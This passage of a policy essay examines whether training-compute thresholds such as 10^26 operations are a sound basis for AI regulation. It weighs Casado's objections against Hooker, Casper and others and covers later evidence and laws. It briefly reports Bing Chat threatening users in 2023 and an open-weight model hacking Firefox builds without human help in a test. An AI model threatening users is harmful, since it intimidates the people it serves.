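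Much of her paper is about how developers improve models without using more training compute. Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily beats Falcon 180B, an older model with more than twenty times as many. Among models with up to 13 billion parameters, the best scores on a public leaderboard rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Parameters aren't the same as compute, since a developer can train a small model on a huge amount of text, but Llama 3 8B also used only about a fifth of Falcon's compute, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. These comparisons show that a fixed threshold becomes a poorer guide to a model's capability as methods improve, but not that extra compute adds little when two developers use the same methods.

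Hooker also points to techniques used after training. A developer can have a model reason step by step, generate several answers and pick the best, or look things up. She cites an estimate that techniques like these can be worth 5 to 20 times as much training compute. At the top of that range, a model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations would perform like one trained with 10^26, and the order's threshold would not account for the gain. A user could also paste sensitive biological data into a long prompt and get something like Casado's model trained on classified information without doing any training.

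The order also left unclear what to count. Some models, known as mixtures of experts, send each piece of text through only a few of their parts, and the order didn't specify whether to count the operations for all the parts or only the active ones. It also didn't explain how to add up the operations when one company continues training another's model. A developer could avoid the biological threshold by keeping biological sequences just under half of the training data. Hooker expected companies to exploit such gaps. Better drafting could close many of them, and Heim and Koessler propose counting only the main training run, on the grounds that later fine-tuning usually added about 1% more operations.

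Hooker's doubts about prediction are harder to address. Scaling laws forecast a model's loss, but legislators need to know when particular dangerous abilities will appear, and researchers have a poor record of predicting that. They often fit scaling laws to fewer than a hundred models. Coding ability has grown fairly predictably with compute, but other abilities have been erratic. This unpredictability is a strong objection to the claim that danger begins at 10^26. It is a weaker objection to the filter argument, whose supporters set the threshold just above existing models because they didn't know what larger ones would do.

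Hooker would replace the fixed number with extra scrutiny each year for the top 5–10% of models on an index that combines several measures of risk, possibly including compute. She compares this to the European Union's poverty line, which is 60% of median income and rises with wages. Her scheme would cover models already in use, so it could easily reach further than Biden's order. But developers would find it hard to know in advance whether their models would be in that top group, and some models would get extra scrutiny even in a year when every model is safe.

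Heim and Koessler reply to Hooker by name and accuse her of lacking nuance about what thresholds are for, though they cite her when they call compute a crude proxy. Both sides want governments to scrutinize some models more closely, whereas Casado first wanted evidence that those models posed a new kind of risk.

### A milder reading of the order

The researchers Narayanan, Kapoor and Bommasani shared several of Casado's concerns, but in *What the executive order means for openness in AI*, published the day after Biden signed the order, they judged it good news on balance for people who favour open models. They opposed licensing and developer liability, and the order contained neither. Every open model at the time was trained with far less compute than the order's threshold of 10^26 operations.

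Narayanan and colleagues doubted that a compute threshold, or any other criterion fixed in advance, could predict how risky an individual model would be, but they thought the reports, taken together, could help the government understand the risks. They worried that people could cheaply fine-tune an open model into something quite different without having to report it, that developers might cluster just below the threshold to avoid paperwork, and that the register might become a step towards licensing. Like Casado, they considered compute a weak measure of risk and valued open models, but they did not think this particular rule did much harm.

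### Waiting for evidence

The direct reply to Casado was *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, by Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025). They quote his article on marginal risk and group him with Governor Newsom and several academics, but warn that these people don't agree on everything.

They object that the available evidence is biased, so a government that waits for it will neglect some risks. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, for example, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Some harms are hard to measure, and others give no warning, such as the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and its crew on its tenth mission, after nine successful ones.

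Casper and colleagues then distinguish rules that limit what developers may do with their systems from rules about process, such as registration and documentation. Food law has both kinds, since it bans some ingredients and requires nutrition labels. They accept that ignorance about AI can be a reason to delay a ban, but they think it is a reason to introduce reporting sooner, because reports produce the missing evidence. They defend compute thresholds on this basis. A badly placed threshold makes some companies do unnecessary paperwork, a burden Casper and colleagues call "practically negligible" next to the possible harms.

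This is a good answer to Casado on the order, since he wanted research on marginal risk. But the cost comparison is too quick, because the paperwork should be weighed against how much the reports reduce the harms, which nobody had measured. They also compare calls for more evidence with the tobacco industry's delaying tactics. That may be a reason to check Casado's motives, and he had declared his interest, but it doesn't show that he was wrong about the evidence.

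Casper and colleagues respond to the fear that reporting leads to tougher rules by arguing that policymakers would adopt any later rules because the evidence had persuaded them. Casado could hardly object to that in principle, but he might still doubt that politicians would wait for such evidence before acting.

### The "black box" claim

Casado told the Senate that researchers had solved the "black box" problem. If engineers could look inside a model and read off its abilities, regulators would have much less need for a rough measure like compute. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reproduces his full sentence, which adds that this progress was "ensuring the integrity of open-source code models". Andreessen Horowitz made the same statement to the UK Parliament.

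A post on X by the journalist Garrison Lovely records Casado and the programmer John Carmack, who also signed the letter to Biden, later admitting that the claim was false. Carmack said he hadn't proofread the letter. By June 2024 Casado was telling Labenz that people who build complex systems often can't predict how those systems will behave. That position is much more defensible than what he had told the Senate, and nearly the opposite of it.

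### Wiener's exchange with Andreessen Horowitz

According to Fortune (2024), Wiener's public letter of 1 July 2024 came a week after a16z published one against SB 1047. His letter, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (Wiener, 2024), answered both a16z and the start-up incubator Y Combinator but did not mention Casado. Wiener denied that the bill would send developers to prison for failing to foresee misuse, since the criminal penalty was for knowingly lying under oath. He also denied that it would ban open models, since the shutdown requirement applied only to models still in the developer's control.

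Y Combinator, not a16z, had complained that 10^26 might not capture the risks of future models. Wiener replied that the figure was a clear way to exclude models that testing had already shown to be incapable of critical harm. This is the filter argument applied to models below the threshold, and it assumes little about those above it. The argument was reasonable for the general models of 2024, but it would not have held for a specialised weapon model, and it would have grown weaker as developers got more capability from less compute. Wiener's amended bill let a new state agency change the figure after 2027.

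Pirate Wires (2024) reported that Jaikumar Ramaswamy, a16z's chief legal officer, sent a 14-page reply in August. Andreessen Horowitz's *Senate Bill 1047* (2024) called the bill's thresholds "arbitrary and shifting" and disputed Wiener's assurance that start-ups were exempt, because several of the firm's own companies had raised well over $100 million to pay for training. Wiener's assurance was too categorical, since Casado knew of private companies planning training runs of that size. But a company may not spend all the money it raises on training one model, and the bill covered a model only if its training also used 10^26 operations.

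The firm made a clearer mistake about fine-tuning. The bill covered anyone who fine-tuned an already covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, and Andreessen Horowitz warned that three existing models exceeded that figure. But developers had trained all three models (GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and Llama 3.1 405B) from scratch. No publicly released model had yet reached 10^26 operations, so there was no covered model to fine-tune. The letter's objection about modified copies was stronger, because the draft set no minimum spending for them. By the time Casado spoke to Krishnan later that month, the bill had a $10 million minimum for fine-tuning.

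The letter also made the comparison with the export controls of the 1990s, using a modern smartphone in place of the Macintosh G4. The comparison is a fair warning that fixed numbers go out of date. Wiener's provision for updating the figure was meant to address this, but the firm objected to that too, arguing that the agency would have too much discretion and might extend the rules to more start-ups.

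## What later evidence and later laws show

### Does compute track capability and danger?

In July 2024, a month after Casado told Labenz that danger and compute were uncorrelated, *Safetywashing* (2024) examined something close to that claim using WMDP, a test of knowledge that could help someone build weapons or attack computers. Experts wrote the test's 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, according to *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). On the biology questions, language models' scores had a correlation of about 0.91 with their training compute, where 1 would be a perfect match. The published figure is negative only because the paper marks models down for hazardous knowledge.

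That is hard to reconcile with "no correlation", at least for general language models. But Casado never denied that larger models know more, and knowing more doesn't necessarily make a model harmful. The experts asked about subjects close to the hazardous ones to avoid publishing anything dangerous, so a high score mostly means that a model knows a lot of biology.

Compute tracks general ability closely enough that Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI models, can estimate a model's compute from its test scores when the developer keeps the figure secret. Epoch fits a curve relating scores to compute for models whose compute it knows, then reads the missing figure off the curve. When it tested this method by leaving out known models one at a time, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and by 4.6 for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2. An error of that size is minor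 across models whose compute differs ten-thousandfold, but it could put a model near a legal threshold on the wrong side. Epoch also had to leave out older, less efficient models and "reasoning" models, which do extra computation while answering, so the relationship holds best among models built with similar methods.

The link between compute and test performance is loose partly because of how researchers score the tests. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) compares how strongly different scores for the same multiple-choice answers correlate with compute. The correlation is strongest for the probability a model assigns to the correct answer and weakest for accuracy. A model can assign steadily more probability to the correct answer and still get no credit for accuracy until that answer becomes more probable than each of the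 wrong ones.

None of this justifies 10^26 in particular. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives WMDP biology scores for four open-weight models, and the top two, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, both scored about 86%. Maverick uses 17 billion parameters for each token, and Meta trained it on about 22 trillion tokens. By the usual rule, that took roughly 2 × 10^24 operations, a fiftieth of the order's threshold. If this kind of knowledge is the danger, models trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations already had it, as Hooker had argued.

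Distillation lowers the compute needed further. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek took a model with 7 billion parameters and trained it on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by a much larger model. The small model, whose total training compute was under 10^24 operations, then solved 55.5% of the problems in a difficult school mathematics competition, compared with 9.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. But somebody had to build the larger model first, so a threshold that covers it can still give the government some warning.

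Casado's point about data has held up better than his point about correlation. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on every combination of published methods and public datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025. Better data improved the models as much as using 12 times as much compute would have, and better model designs as much as using 3.7 times as much. Their largest runs used only 10^19 operations, so the relative gains may differ for frontier models.

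The specialised biological models that worried Casado also depend heavily on data. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, trained its Evo 2 model on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, using about 2 × 10^24 operations, more than twenty times the order's threshold for biological models. But the institute left out viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants, and the model performed poorly on them, as intended. Counting operations would not distinguish it from a model trained on those viruses. AlphaFold 2, which Casado named as the more worrying kind of system, used less than 10^22 operations and would have fallen below even the biological threshold.

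### Was progress slowing down?

In August 2024 Casado told Krishnan that models seemed to be slowing down. On one measure he was right about OpenAI. In November 2026 Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, published data in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) on how well its models predict a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The measure is log-perplexity, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct next token, so a lower number is better (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*).

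In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluation organisation METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Expressed as a probability, the typical chance a model gave to the correct token rose by about 2% a year in the first period and 17% a year in the second. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that GPT-5.2 was barely better on this measure than GPT-4, which was almost three years older.

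The models improved a great deal in those years anyway, because OpenAI was getting more out of reinforcement learning after pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that GPT-4o and o3, a later reasoning model, had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a forum thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous author points out that the best scores on Epoch's index began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, around the time Casado said progress was slowing. Epoch AI also found an acceleration on three of the four measures it examined, so Casado was wrong to expect progress to level off.

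It is less clear how much of the recent fall in loss came from more compute. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), another forum writer suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and caught up. If so, much of the improvement came from larger runs, but better algorithms could produce the same curve. Pachocki's chart plots loss against dates. Raschka says he would love to see it plotted against training operations, which would help separate the two explanations. The sample of code is also small, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the curve's shape is partly an artefact of measurement.

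Loss can also improve faster without a matching speedup in capability. METR has observed that OpenAI's loss began improving faster in 2026 but two capability indices did not, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). One hypothesis is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, warns that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning. A count of training operations can include reinforcement learning, but not the computation a model does later, while answering.

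### Has anyone demonstrated a new danger?

Casado wanted a demonstration of danger before the government acted, and the best experiment so far on AI assistance in biology gives him some support. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published by Hong and colleagues in February 2026, reported a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. High scores on written tests may therefore overstate how much a model helps someone in the laboratory. But a trial of that size could easily miss a moderate effect, and the models have improved since.

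The evidence on computer security is more worrying. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, hacked six versions of the Firefox browser without human help, for about $1,000 each. It studied published security fixes to work out what had been wrong with the software. Attackers can use the same method against people who haven't yet updated.

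Attackers have long used that method, so the result might not count as a marginal risk under Casado's strict definition. It probably does under the usual definition, because a cheap automated attack lets more people strike before users update. Epoch tested whether one model could do this and did not measure how the ability changes with compute, so the result supports concern about capable models more than any particular threshold.

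### When did a model pass 10^26 operations?

No developer is known to have reached 10^26 operations by August 2024, when Casado said the industry had already caught up with the threshold. The first model to exceed it was Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, less than sixteen months after Biden signed the order. Casado's "a year and a half" was therefore wrong when he said it, though close to the time the industry ended up taking.

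Trump had revoked the order four weeks earlier, but xAI had probably been training Grok 3 while the order was still in force. Epoch AI estimates that training the model took 4.6 × 10^26 operations, and *Grok 3 Scales Up* describes a cluster of 200,000 H100 chips. Under Clark's assumptions about efficiency, the whole cluster would have taken 33 days to do that much computation. Renting the chips for that long would have cost about $320 million.

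xAI was less than two years old, so in one sense a start-up did get there first. But it had raised $6 billion in a single round in May 2024, from investors that included Andreessen Horowitz. The "pretty modest start-up" in Casado's example had raised $130 million. His claim that even small companies reached the threshold very quickly has little support in the public record.

The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. Epoch's list from mid-2025 has 33 models at or above 10^25 operations, but only Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 have estimates above 10^26. The estimate for Claude Opus 4, 1.5 × 10^26, is speculative, and Epoch thought the true figure could be as low as 5 × 10^25.

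In May 2025 Epoch projected that about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 training operations by the start of 2027, with a low scenario of 10 and a high scenario of 80. The true count is uncertain because most leading developers keep their training compute secret. Anthropic partly broke with that practice on 4 December 2026, when its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models it released that year had used less than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). In the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) notes that the figure includes training after pretraining, and a reply points out that the very largest Claude models may still have exceeded 10^26.

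Biden's officials had set the 10^26 threshold above every existing model so that it would cover the next generation. Three years later, a leading company was building some of its best models below it, which counts against the choice of that number. McCandlish said that compute is a worse measure of frontier progress than people expect, because many recent gains came from better algorithms. Midha had predicted this in 2024. Yet McCandlish reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from Casado. He thinks the more efficient models still need oversight, so he wants a lower threshold, combined with attention to what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research.

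### The export limits of the 1990s

Casado said the limits of the late 1990s had more or less disappeared. He didn't name them, but he probably meant American export controls on fast computers. Officials measured the speed of these computers in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. From 1996, an American company needed a licence to sell a computer faster than 7,000 MTOPS to a civilian buyer in a country such as China or Russia, or one faster than 2,000 MTOPS to a military buyer there.

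Ordinary business computers kept catching up with these limits, and buyers could also link several slower machines together. President Clinton raised the limits several times, eventually to 85,000 MTOPS in January 2001, and President George W. Bush raised them to 190,000 a year later. The limit for civilian buyers had risen 27-fold in six years, doubling about every 15 months. In 2006 the Commerce Department replaced MTOPS with a different measure of speed.

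Casado is right that the numbers went out of date quickly, but the controls didn't disappear. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, again based partly on the chips' performance.

The comparison with the 2023 order is also weaker than it looks. An export limit is meant to keep machines from certain buyers, so an outdated limit blocks harmless sales while determined buyers find a way round it. An outdated reporting threshold mostly produces unnecessary reports. Developers also can't avoid the threshold by linking slower machines, because it counts total operations, however many machines share the work. However, a training threshold may have to be lowered as algorithms improve, whereas export officials only had to keep raising their limits as hardware improved.

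### What lawmakers chose

California kept the 10^26 threshold in SB 53, another of Wiener's bills, which Newsom signed in September 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run. This removes one of the ambiguities that Casado and Hooker had complained about. The heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state. The law does not require developers to be able to shut a model down, as SB 1047 would have.

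The revenue condition exempts Casado's start-up with $104 million of chips from the heaviest duties, unless its sales are already very large. It does not make 10^26 a better measure of danger. If McCandlish's figures are right, most of the Claude models released in 2026 fell outside the definition, even though Anthropic is easily large enough to qualify as a developer. He said an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, had escaped regulation because the rules rely on compute.

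New York chose the same number in its RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to bring it close to California's law, including the $500 million revenue test. The version legislators passed that June also covered models distilled from a frontier model at a cost of more than $5 million, in an attempt to deal with the spread of capabilities from large models to small ones.

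The European Union set its threshold at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the one in Biden's order. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than that poses "systemic risk", and requires the developer to test the model, reduce risks and report serious incidents. The developer can argue that its model doesn't pose such a risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold for other reasons, such as its capabilities or number of users. The Act therefore lets officials correct both kinds of mistake in Casado's example of two models, although they would have to know that the small, dangerous one existed, and it might be too specialised to count as general-purpose.

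A similar threshold may now return to federal law. Since June 2026, Anthropic has argued for a threshold of 10^25 operations for large developers, which McCandlish said might affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, opposes a draft bill that would use the same number. In October he wrote that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He later estimated that the leading models use roughly 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). At Clark's 2024 prices, a run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million, so Sacks's worry is reasonable unless the bill also exempts companies with little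 revenue.

Trump's order of 2 June 2026 doesn't use compute. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) requires agencies to develop classified tests of what AI models can do in cyberattack and defence. The director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers may ask the government whether a model qualifies, and may give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners. The order states that it doesn't authorise compulsory licensing or approval.

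Testing what a model can do avoids the main weakness of the 10^26 threshold, because it covers efficient models with dangerous cyber skills and exempts huge harmless ones. But it gives up the early warning that a compute count provides. A classified threshold is also harder to plan around than a published one. The order's tests cover only cyber capability, while Biden's definition also included biological weapons and the evasion of human control.

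Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden see some continuity with Biden, who obtained voluntary testing commitments from developers in 2023. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, they add that companies that decline to take part may be at a disadvantage for government contracts. That gives large AI companies a reason to volunteer, but it wouldn't motivate someone secretly building Casado's million-dollar model from classified data.
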